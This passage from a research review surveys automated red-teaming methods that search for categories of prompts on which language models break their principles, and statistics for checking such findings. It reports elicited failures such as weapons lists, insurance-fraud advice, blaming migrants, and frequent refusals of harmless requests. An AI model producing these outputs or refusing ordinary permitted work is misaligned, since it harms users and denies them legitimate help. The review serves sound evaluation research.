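The baseline drew categories at random from the category generator and kept the best one. Rahn and colleagues liken this to simulating a deployment. Every method could send 102,400 prompts to the target model, enough to score 6,400 categories at 16 prompts each. The table gives the best category's score for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs.

| Principle | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
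|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the user | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 10.4 | 9.14 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Claiming a personal history | 2.32 | 9.99 | 9.55 |
| Claiming a physical form | 3.15 | 8.73 | 7.60 |
| Racism | −2.25 | 7.12 | 6.00 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Self-preservation | −1.10 | 7.73 | 6.22 |
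| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Torture and cruelty | −1.44 | 5.75 | 3.50 |
| Unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling on every principle. Category-Level RL usually did better by the end, but Query-Category Iteration found good categories with fewer prompts, which matters if the target model is expensive. The results were similar for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini on four of the principles. Rahn and colleagues describe results on seven models and 12 principles, but the measured comparison covers 24 of the 84 combinations. For the three Claude models, they give only examples.

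Random sampling is a weak baseline. A stronger one would be to ask a capable language model for categories likely to break each principle. Rahn and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they made training data for the reward models, but didn't include it in the comparison.

The table also comes from searches with the filter off. On GPT-4.1-Mini and the abuse principle, the best category from one run of Category-Level RL scored 9.1, compared with −1.5 for random sampling, but it consisted of more than ten attributes describing users who demand insults in Spanish. Rahn and colleagues say that the unfiltered categories often look like jailbreak attempts. They do not compare filtered searches with random sampling, so it is unclear how much the algorithms help find the innocent-looking categories that the researchers care about most.

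The filtered searches did produce striking examples. GPT-4.1-Mini often included illegal weapons when asked for brief lists of prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude 3.5 Haiku often blamed migrants when asked in Russian for a set number of honest drawbacks of Paris for tourists. Rahn and colleagues also measured the failure rate for this last category, and a judge found the behaviour in 29.2% of answers.

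Other examples are more debatable. When asked for a chatty Chinese essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood. That breaks the rule against claiming a life history, but many people who request such an essay would expect it in the first person. Training the behaviour away might make the model a worse writer.

### SURF: reweighting a fixed list of attributes

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a simpler search that draws on abstractive red-teaming. SURF looks for behaviour that is right in some situations and wrong in others, such as refusing a request. Only its search for wrongful refusals concerns safety training, and that search does find some.

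SURF starts from a fixed list of attributes, which a language model extracted from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. In each round, the program draws up to five attributes for each of 360 prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the unwanted behaviour, with scores above 70 reserved for clear failures. A buffer keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. The weight of attribute a in the next round is

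w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

Here sⱼ is the score of prompt j in the buffer, Aⱼ is the set of attributes used to write it, and 1[a ∈ Aⱼ] is 1 if a is among them and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight gives the probability of drawing each attribute. Take an invented buffer with three prompts:

| Prompt's attributes | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal wording; mentions money | 90 |
| Formal wording; asks for yes or no | 80 |
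| Mentions money | 40 |

"Formal wording" gets a weight of 170, "mentions money" 130 and "asks for yes or no" 80. The weights total 380, so the categories' probabilities in the next round are 45%, 34% and 21%.

An attribute that appears in no buffered prompt has a weight of zero, so by this formula it can't return later in the same run. This probably explains why separate runs settle on different attributes, and why Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel. The formula also ignores prompts that didn't make the buffer. If "formal wording" had also appeared in 200 prompts that the model answered properly, those prompts wouldn't change its weight. So the weights can guide a search, but a high weight isn't evidence that an attribute raises the failure rate.

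Murray and colleagues searched for five behaviours in seven models. The table gives the share of each search's 75 final prompts on which the model showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
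| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Cold analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

These are success rates for the search, not failure rates in ordinary use. The 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means that SURF could fill its list with harmless requests that the model refused, such as one for a programming function that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Opus 4.5's low figure could mean that it refuses few harmless requests or that SURF missed the ones it refuses. Murray and colleagues describe refusals and contradictions as the highest-scoring behaviours, but in these figures cold analysis averages 65%, compared with 33% for contradiction.

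Murray and colleagues generally tested the models without a system prompt. When they added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but didn't disappear, so users of a finished product would probably see fewer of them. They also reworded the prompts to see whether the failures persisted, and traced some of Tülu 3's failures to its training data.

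SURF returns a list of prompts with their attributes. A person or a language model still has to turn that list into a category by deciding which attributes the failing prompts share, but the attributes are already written as sentences to choose from.

### Searching combinations of known concepts

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for failure categories in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The failures are wrong judgments about driving scenes and household hazards. They could hurt someone if the model controlled a car or a robot, but they don't involve breaking safety training.

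The Revelio system needs a list of concepts written by people, 30 for driving (such as "cyclist", "far" and "foggy") and 33 for the home. A category is a set of concepts that can occur together. A simulator renders random driving scenes containing the concepts in a set, and an image generator draws the home scenes. Written rules determine the correct answer from the concepts, so no judge has to read the model's response. If the model fails on at least 60% of a set's images, the set counts as a failure mode.

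Thirty concepts allow about a billion sets, but Chaudhary and colleagues limited each search to 1,000 calls to the target model. With five images per set, that is enough for 200 sets. One of their two methods is a beam search, which tests single concepts first, keeps five, extends each with one more concept, and so on. To choose which sets to keep, it ranks each set C by

failure rate of C − λ · (largest overlap between C and a set already chosen)

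The overlap of two sets is the number of concepts they share divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two sets combined. {cyclist, rain} and {cyclist, fog} share one concept of three, so their overlap is 0.33. The constant λ sets how strongly the search avoids near-duplicates.

The other method uses half its budget for a beam search, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts failure rates for untested sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It picks the next set using one randomly drawn version of the predictions that is consistent with the data, so uncertain sets also get some tests.

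Chaudhary and colleagues wanted a statistical model that could capture complicated combinations of concepts, but the version they chose measures similarity by counting shared concepts. This is mathematically equivalent to giving each concept a weight and adding up the weights, so the model can't represent two concepts that cause failures only together. Their own tests found strong combined effects. For example, an obstruction plus a traffic cone led to failure 5.7% of the time, when their separate effects predicted 39.7%. Even so, a more flexible version found only about half as many failure modes in driving, perhaps because 200 sets are too few to learn combinations from.

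With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in driving, 5% of randomly chosen sets were failure modes, compared with 24% for the beam search and 27% for the Gaussian process. The relative advantage over random choice was smaller for weaker models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 38% for random choice, 48% for the beam search and 60.5% for the Gaussian process.

Five images per set is a very small sample, since three wrong answers are enough for a set to count as a failure mode. A set with a true failure rate of 20% would count as one about 6% of the time by chance, so a search that tests 200 sets and keeps the worst will include some that qualified by chance. Chaudhary and colleagues checked for this by testing each search's ten worst sets on 20 new images. The results held up in driving, where the Gaussian process's sets had average failure rates of 94% to 100%, depending on the model. They often didn't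 hold up in the home, where, for example, the ten worst sets that the beam search found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only 2% of new images.

Some of the household failures weren't the target model's fault either. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 household images, on which the model had given 21 wrong answers. Ten of these were clear errors. The researchers attributed four others to faulty images and seven to debatable labels, such as whether a covered electrical outlet near a toddler is a risk.

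### Searching first or summarising afterwards

Each direct search tests one model on one principle or behaviour. Rahn and colleagues used 102,400 prompts for each principle, so running one algorithm once on all 12 principles took 1.2 million prompts for Llama alone. SURF's typical settings allow 108,000 prompts for each behaviour, although its scores usually levelled off earlier. Anyone can regroup an existing collection of failures, such as Perez and colleagues', without sending the target model another prompt. For a team that already has thousands of varied failures, summarising them probably takes less compute. Direct search makes more sense for rare failures or a new rule with no failures on record.

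Direct search also avoids most of the validator calls that made Zhong and colleagues' method slow. It generates its prompts from the description, so they can be assumed to match it. Because it collects passing answers as well as failures, it can be used to estimate a failure rate, which isn't possible from WildTeaming's collection of successful jailbreaks.

Failure rates are harder to interpret when the search runs first and the failures are grouped afterwards. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 48.27% per skill across 126 skills. The search was trained to provoke errors, so this is the failure rate on the questions it learned to generate, not on ordinary questions about the same skills.

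Prompts from user logs are the most natural, and Rahn and colleagues come close by training their query generator on such logs. SURF's prompts may be stranger, because each has to fit up to five attributes that may never occur together in practice, although its judge is instructed to favour realistic prompts. Freezing the query generator's weights doesn't fully protect Category-Level RL from odd prompts. In the abuse example, one attribute specified the exact word that ends the prompt, so the description still included a trick phrase found through training.

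These searches don't reward a description for matching many users' prompts. The number of failures from a category in deployment is the number of prompts, times the share that fit the description, times the failure rate among those that fit, and the searches estimate only the failure rate. Category-Level RL tends to add attributes as training proceeds, which raises the score but shrinks the category. The result can resemble the play set in a lighthouse, with a high failure rate and almost no matching prompts. Rahn and colleagues could have estimated the share by checking their best descriptions against a sample of WildChat, but they don't report doing so.

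Chaudhary and colleagues object to grouping failures afterwards because the people or language models doing the grouping have biases that can hide the real causes. A fixed list of concepts also introduces bias, but before the search begins. All of Revelio's weather settings are in daytime, so it can't discover that a model drives badly at night. SURF's list is far longer, but it reflects the training data of one open model, and commercial models may have weaknesses tied to prompts that this data lacks. Rahn and colleagues' generators can write new attributes, so their search depends least on a list.

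That freedom makes it less certain that the prompts fit the description. A simulator told to place a cyclist in the road will place one, but a language model may write prompts that don't match its instructions. One of Rahn and colleagues' categories for Llama asks for advertisements that reflect the social attitudes of the early 20th century, yet two of its three example prompts ask about the 1950s. The score therefore applies to the prompts the query generator writes from that description. The tested model could fail more or less often on prompts that people wrote to fit the same description.

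## How is a description tested on new inputs?

The methods described so far return a description with a supporting number, such as a difference score or a failure rate. They usually compute that number on the same inputs they used to find the description, so it tends to be too high. To learn how well the description predicts failures, a team has to test it on inputs the method didn't use.

### The procedure

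1. Freeze the description. The team fixes its exact wording, the number of prompts to test and the rule for what counts as a failure.
2. Obtain new inputs.
3. Check membership. A person or a validator decides whether the description is true of each input before anyone sees the target model's answers.
4. Sample several answers to each input, since they can differ.
5. Judge the answers, ideally with a judge that doesn't know which inputs the team has assigned to the category.
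6. Compare the failure rate with that of controls, which are inputs outside the category that resemble its members in other ways, such as topic, language and length.

Freezing a description is difficult because people often work out what they meant by it when they look at the matches. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a researcher who wanted to examine texts about gender. Many of the matches only contained gendered pronouns, and the researcher realised that the interesting texts were those showing a power imbalance between people. A team can reword a description while exploring, but needs new inputs to test the new wording.

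The comparison with controls does the same job as lift, but it also rules out topic, language or length as the reason for the difference. (Editing a single prompt to add or remove the feature is a stricter comparison, and it bears on what causes the failure.)

Several answers to one prompt aren't independent evidence. Suppose a team samples five answers to each of 200 prompts, and a prompt that fails once nearly always fails again. The 1,000 answers then carry little more information than 200 would, and an analysis that treats them as separate observations will greatly understate the uncertainty. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, avoids this with a bootstrap clustered by task. This method draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of a task together, and recalculates the rate, repeating the process many times to measure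 how much the rate varies. In the example above, each cluster would be the five answers to one prompt.

### Where the new inputs come from

The easiest source of new inputs is the search itself. The team sets aside some of the collected prompts before the proposer sees them, as Zhong and colleagues did when they reserved half of each text collection for checking D5's descriptions. But held-out prompts have the same quirks as the rest. For example, most questions held out from Perez and colleagues' "invisible" search would also contain the word "invisible". Many searches also generate new prompts by varying old ones, so a random split leaves near-copies of the same prompt on both sides. Splitting by search run instead of by prompt reduces this overlap but not the shared quirks. Held-out results can therefore show that a description separates failures from passes within one search, but not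 how often ordinary users would encounter the failure.

A team can also have a language model write new prompts that fit the description. This works even for very rare categories and produces as many prompts as the team can test. The prompts are biased toward the model's idea of the category. For example, a model asked for requests framed as fiction may write a hundred similar detective stories, or stories tamer than a determined user would write. The same model should write the control prompts, since otherwise the comparison is partly between machine-written and human-written prompts.

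Real traffic avoids both problems, but few of its prompts will fit a narrow description, so the team has to search many messages to find enough. Traffic also depends on the model deployed at the time. Users who learn that a model refuses a certain kind of request may stop sending it, and the category will then look rarer than it would be for a more permissive model. Most outside researchers have only public logs, which may be years old.

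Agreement between two of these sources is probably stronger evidence than a larger sample from one, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not that source's bias.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team searching for descriptions tries 60 candidates on 20 prompts each. The best is "the user presents the request as a school assignment", with six failures (30%). The team freezes the wording and has a language model write 200 new prompts that fit the description and 200 controls on the same topics that don't mention school. The team samples five answers to each prompt and counts the prompt as failing if the judge marks at least three as failures.

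| Prompts | Number | Fail | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the search | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| New, in the category | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| New, controls | 200 | 8 | 4% | 2% to 8% |

To find out whether chance could explain the gap between 12% and 4%, the team assumes that the category makes no difference. The best estimate of the common failure rate is then 32 out of 400, or 8%. With two groups of 200, the difference between their rates would typically vary around zero by

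√(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.027

The observed difference of 0.08 is about 2.9 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Prompts in the category seem to fail about three times as often as the controls, but much less often than the search suggested.

### Why the rate falls

The main reason is selection. Suppose all 60 candidates had a true failure rate of 12%. Each would fail on 2.4 of its 20 prompts on average, but some would fail on more by chance. A given candidate has a 2.6% chance of six or more failures, and the chance that at least one of the 60 reaches six is about 79%. The team would then report a failure rate of at least 30% for a description that is no better than the rest. The interval of 15% to 52% doesn't account for this selection, because its formula assumes that the team chose the description before seeing the results.

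The same effect applies to scores. Rahn and colleagues compared their search methods by the best category each one found, as scored by the same reward model that had guided the search. A category with the highest score among thousands will usually score lower on new prompts. Their comparison with random sampling is less affected, because the baseline's best category benefits from the same kind of luck.

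The rate can also fall because the original prompts shared more than the description mentions. If the school assignments in the search were also unusually long and polite, new prompts that only mention school may cause failures less often. Errors by the judge contribute too, since a search that keeps whatever the judge marks as a failure also keeps the judge's mistakes. The drop in D5's scores when people judged new texts could have come from the validator's errors as well as from selection.

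### Correcting for 60 candidates

How convincing a p-value of 0.003 is depends on how many of the 60 descriptions the team tested on new prompts. If it tested only the one about school assignments, the usual threshold of 0.05 is fine, because the team didn't choose that description for its result on those prompts. If it tested all 60 and reports the best, it needs to correct for the number of tests, because there is about a 17% chance that at least one of 60 useless descriptions gets a p-value of 0.003 or less.

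The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, so the school assignments description would fail. The correction limits the chance of any false discovery, which may be too strict for a team that only wants a useful list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among those reported. At a rate of 10%, it would accept the school assignments description if at least one other description had done about as well, since the second smallest of 60 p-values must be at most 0.10 × 2/60, or about 0.0033.

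Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, build a correction into the search. Their basic procedure spends half of its queries to the target model on finding candidate behaviours and the other half on testing them with new queries. It then converts each p-value into an e-value, E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose beforehand. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is nothing to discover. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the behaviour is real, so a large value is evidence for the behaviour. The procedure, called eBH, then accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

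k · E[k] / K ≥ 1/α

Here E[k] is the k-th largest e-value, K is the number of candidates and α is the false discovery rate that the team will tolerate. With 60 candidates and an α of 0.1, a description accepted on its own needs an e-value of at least 600, but ten descriptions accepted together need only 60 each. If κ is 0.1, the p-value of 0.003 becomes an e-value of about 19, so this basic form of eBH would accept the description about school assignments only if at least 32 other descriptions had e-values at least as high.

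In return, the guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another. This matters for failure categories because many candidates are paraphrases or overlap heavily. A team can also multiply successive e-values for one description, which lets it add a batch of prompts when a result is unclear. Adding prompts until an ordinary p-value falls below the threshold would produce too many false discoveries.

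Madras and colleagues also propose DISCO, which sets K to the number of candidates actually tested. With eBH, the team has to fix K in advance, and setting it twice as high as necessary doubles the evidence each candidate needs. To keep the guarantee, DISCO stops testing a candidate once its e-value reaches a preset ceiling or it has had a preset number of rounds. It also gives the search only the broad range that each e-value falls in.

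Without a correction, the tested search methods had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. Applying the eBH correction lowered these rates to about the target of 0.1 but also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. This loss matters for safety work because a missed category may cause harm in deployment, while a false one mostly wastes time.

The team can avoid this trade-off by using a lenient threshold on the first new sample, then using a second one to test only the descriptions that pass. If only the school assignments description passes, the second sample involves one test and the threshold is 0.05. If the true rates are 12% and 4%, the description would pass that test about 84% of the time with another 200 prompts in each group. The second sample also gives a failure rate that selection hasn't inflated, whereas the 12% would be too high if the team had picked it as the best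 of 60. However, a second sample can't remove a bias that both samples share. If the same language model wrote both sets of prompts, both would reflect the narrow range of school assignments it tends to write.

### Errors in deciding membership

A fair test needs a representative set of inputs from the category, including ones the model handles well. Automated slice discovery doesn't provide one, because it looks for areas where a model does badly. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Johnson and colleagues (2023) that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does well on the full set of inputs that fit the slice's description.

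The system SemSlicer labels every text in a data set by whether it fits a criterion. A language model can turn the criterion into a yes-or-no question, and GPT-4 labels eight example texts. A smaller model, Flan-T5, then answers the question for every text. A keyword search would take less computation but misses too many relevant texts. For hotel reviews about location, searching for the word "location" found 6% of the relevant reviews, and searching for a longer list of phrases, written after reading 30% of them, found 65%.

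Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known, from data sets of online comments, hate speech, product reviews and hotel reviews. The best fully automatic version averaged an F1 score of 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for a version in which a researcher helped write and edit the question. For 6,000 comments, they estimate that each slice would cost $0.26 to $1.70 with the automatic versions, up to $9.56 with human help, and $432 with crowdworkers. Checking 60 descriptions against those comments would cost about $100 with the best automatic version and about $26,000 with crowdworkers.

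The automatic version did worst on the online comments, where each slice made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of the data and the average F1 score was 56.8%. Its main problem was wrongly including texts. Yang and colleagues read 40 of these apparent errors and argue that 24 did belong and that the human labellers had missed them.

Membership errors usually pull the measured failure rate towards that of the controls. If a share s of the texts that a validator accepts really belong to the category, then

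measured rate = s × (rate for members) + (1 − s) × (rate for non-members)

With true rates of 12% and 4%, and s at 70%, the measured rate is 9.6%. The dilution is far worse for rare categories in real traffic. Suppose one message in 1,000 fits the description, and the validator accepts 90% of the members and 1% of everything else. From 200,000 messages, it would accept 180 members and about 2,000 others, so s would be about 8% and the measured rate 4.7%. A real category would then be hard to distinguish from the controls. Having a stronger model or a person recheck only the 2,200 or so accepted messages would remove most of the dilution.

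Imperfect labels can be good enough when the differences in accuracy are large. For the four data sets, Yang and colleagues checked whether SemSlicer's slices led to the same conclusions as the true ones about where a classifier did significantly worse. SemSlicer identified all seven weak slices, where accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points below average, and wrongly flagged one other. These were errors in detecting toxicity, hate speech and sentiment, not safety failures. It may also be harder to judge whether a prompt fits a category such as "the user presents the request as fiction" than whether a comment mentions a religion.

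### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share f of acceptable results as failures and misses a share m of real failures. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will report a rate of

p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The judge must do better than guessing, so that 1 − f − m is above zero. To estimate f and m, people label a sample of results that the judge has also labelled, called a calibration set.

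In the worked example, suppose people labelled 100 acceptable and 100 failing prompts, and the judge was wrong on 3% of the acceptable ones and missed 20% of the failures.

| Prompts | Judge's rate | Corrected rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category | 12% | 11.7% | 5% to 19% |
| Controls | 4% | 1.3% | 0% to 7% |

The correction barely changes the category's rate, because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Most of the failures reported for the controls, however, were false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the false-positive rate dominates the error when failures are rare. The correction raises the ratio between the two groups from 3 to 9, and the ratio would be infinite if the false-positive rate f were 4%. The difference between the groups rises only from 8 points to 10.4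 and depends much less on the exact value of f, so it is the safer figure to report.

The intervals are wider than before because f and m are also estimates. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten examples of each kind and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. With failures this rare, most of the labels should go to acceptable results, because uncertainty about f matters much more than uncertainty about m.

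A judge that misses most failures can make a bad category look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for AI agents that handle customers' transactions, which caught only about 20% of the known kinds of failure. If such a judge raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 20%, and a reported rate of 0% would give almost no information about the true rate. The paper also warns against mixing units. In the worked example, f and m have to describe verdicts on whole prompts, based on five answers each, because the judge's error rate on single answers would differ.

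The correction is most likely to mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the category and the controls. If the judge wrongly flags 11% of acceptable school-assignment prompts but only 3% of acceptable controls, the category's true failure rate would be about 1.4%, compared with 1.3% for the controls. The judge's errors would then explain nearly the entire gap between the measured failure rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. For biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − f − m was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using a single calibration for both models produced at least one estimate that confidently favoured the wrong model.

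The accuracy of safety judges seems to vary with the kind of text they judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a judge's miss rate on harmful answers rose by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the answers changed. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese text. All seven missed most of the unsafe answers hidden in acrostics, and the median judge wrongly flagged 42% of the safe answers to prompts that asked the model to join pieces of text together.

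*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average, with accuracy that varied by attack, target model and topic. The judges are probably more accurate on a typical set of answers, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out refusals that are easy to judge. The paper also shows a risk of sampling many answers per prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers and a team samples ten per prompt, counting any flagged answer as a failure would fail about 26% of prompts whose answers are all acceptable. Requiring most of the answers to be flagged, or reporting the average share flagged, avoids this.

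*ScopeBench* presents its uncorrected rates as the main result and the corrected ones as a check on how much the judge's errors could matter, which seems sensible when the calibration set is small. In a test as small as the worked example, where the judge flagged only 32 of the 400 prompts, a person could read the answers to all 32 and remove the false alarms. To find what the judge missed, they would also need to read the answers to random samples of the other 368 prompts, one from the category and one from the controls.

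## How often do descriptions pass such tests?

Descriptions of failures often don't hold up on new inputs. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), people described groups of images on which a model did badly, and only about half of the testable descriptions were correct. Other researchers have measured whether methods can rediscover known failure patterns, whether failures persist after rewording, and whether people can use descriptions to predict failures. Most of this work concerns wrong answers and image errors, so it applies only indirectly to broken safety rules.

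### Rediscovering known patterns

Researchers who already know a model's failure patterns can check whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failure patterns, called slices, and the method Domino found 36% of them. Stringham and colleagues used naturally occurring patterns in exam questions, which were labeled by attributes such as subject or the school standard tested. They counted a label as a known failure pattern if the target model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong.

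They compared four methods, with GPT-4o writing the descriptions in each:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the target model got wrong and asks what they have in common. GPT-4o sees none that the target model got right.
- D5, the system of Zhong and colleagues, compares the wrongly answered questions with the rightly answered ones.
- IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues published in 2023, looks for regions of the embedding space that contain many errors. A language model describes each region, then refines the description using similar questions from outside it.
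- Mapper graphs divide the embedding space into small overlapping clusters, then merge neighbouring clusters as long as the product of coverage and error ratio rises.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Only the best rating for each known pattern counted, and the table gives the average of these ratings.

| Target model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
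|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not given |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
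| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

One known pattern was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that mentioned multiplying or dividing fractions and whole numbers together scored 4. One about word problems with several operations on fractions scored 3, and one about fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", scored 2. After reading such cases, Stringham and colleagues concluded that a description scoring 4 is usually detailed enough to teach to people, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important. Direct prompting met that standard on average in one of the seven settings and came close in another. IntegrAI's best score was 3.25, on Claude 3 Opus's errors when it also received the model's written reasoning.

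The scale is lenient toward vague descriptions. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI's description scored 3 even though it mentioned "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit much of a mathematics exam. The judge, o3-mini, seems reliable. On the descriptions from direct prompting, its scores and a person's differed by 0.051 points on average, and their weighted Cohen's κ was 0.74 or 0.84, depending on how heavily large disagreements counted. Stringham and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the other methods.

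Direct prompting beat D5 in six of the seven settings, although it never saw a question that the model had answered correctly. The score rewards finding the known patterns and doesn't penalize false ones, so D5 gets no credit for removing descriptions that fit the correctly answered questions equally well. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to compare failures with passing inputs. The known patterns are also mostly subjects, so a list of the failed questions' subjects is bound to match some of them. On harmful requests, direct prompting might return little more than a list of topics.

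The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to look for, which nobody would know in practice. Fewer patterns didn't make the task easier, since no method in the table scored above 3.00 on GPT-4o's single pattern. Adding the target model's written reasoning had mixed effects. When it lowered the score, as it did for D5 on Claude 3 Opus (from 3.33 to 2.42), the descriptions had often shifted from mathematical concepts to general remarks about complexity or the number of steps.

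### Whether a description holds for everything it covers

A description can fit every failure in a group and still be wrong about the model, because the group may leave out the many similar inputs that the model handled well. Johnson and colleagues tested for this with a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs. They chose five objects, including giraffes, trains and broccoli, and made 60 groups of photographs of them. Domino produced 20. PlaneSpot, a similar method that also considers the model's errors when clustering, produced another 20. The remaining 20 were random samples of photographs in which the model missed the object.

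Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had made them. For each group, they looked at up to 20 photographs with the model's misses marked, then wrote one description that fitted as many photographs as possible. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To test a description, the researchers ranked photographs of the same object by how closely they matched the description, then picked by hand up to 40 that fitted it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. Of the 136 descriptions with at least 15 matching photographs, 70 were correct.

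| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino did better than random misses, and this was the only statistically significant difference in correctness. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the 20-point cut-off.

The true success rate may be lower than 51%. The researchers excluded 44 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs, and a description that matches so few would rarely help predict an error even if correct. The comparison photographs were the 100 closest to the phrase "a photo of" followed by the object's name. These probably show the object clearly, so the model may do better on them than on an average photograph. If so, even an arbitrary description could show a gap, which might partly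 explain why a third of the descriptions of random misses passed.

How well a description fitted its group didn't predict whether it was correct. For groups found by Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of photographs a description fitted and its correctness was 0.06. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from these two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods look for groups with many errors and so pick the worst examples of a concept. Suppose that a model misses 20 of 200 giraffes standing behind fences. A method that returns mostly those 20 will lead people to write "giraffes behind fences", although the model recognises 90% of such giraffes.

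This result weakens some of the evidence for other methods. For example, Huang and colleagues' raters judged only how well the failures in a cluster fitted together and matched its description. In Johnson and colleagues' study, these qualities were almost unrelated to whether the description was right about the model.

Participants also disagreed about what the photographs in a group had in common. All three participants wrote equivalent descriptions, such as broccoli on pizza, for 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different ones for 30%. Some wrong descriptions may therefore be reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous group. Several participants wanted to see more photographs to check their description before submitting it. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that would retrieve counterexamples, because most existing tools retrieve the inputs that best support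 a description.

### New wordings and new samples

SURF returns prompts rather than descriptions, so Murray and colleagues tested whether a failure depends on the exact wording of a prompt. They took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version, or 90,000 answers per search. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, but it was low in a search for unneeded mathematics. Rewording the prompts reduced the rate only slightly.

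SURF keeps a prompt based on one scored answer, so some of its prompts could easily have been flukes. The test suggests that most weren't, though a prompt near the top of the list may still get a good answer more often than a bad one. The rewordings stay close to prompts that had already caused a failure, but a description would also cover prompts that differ much more.

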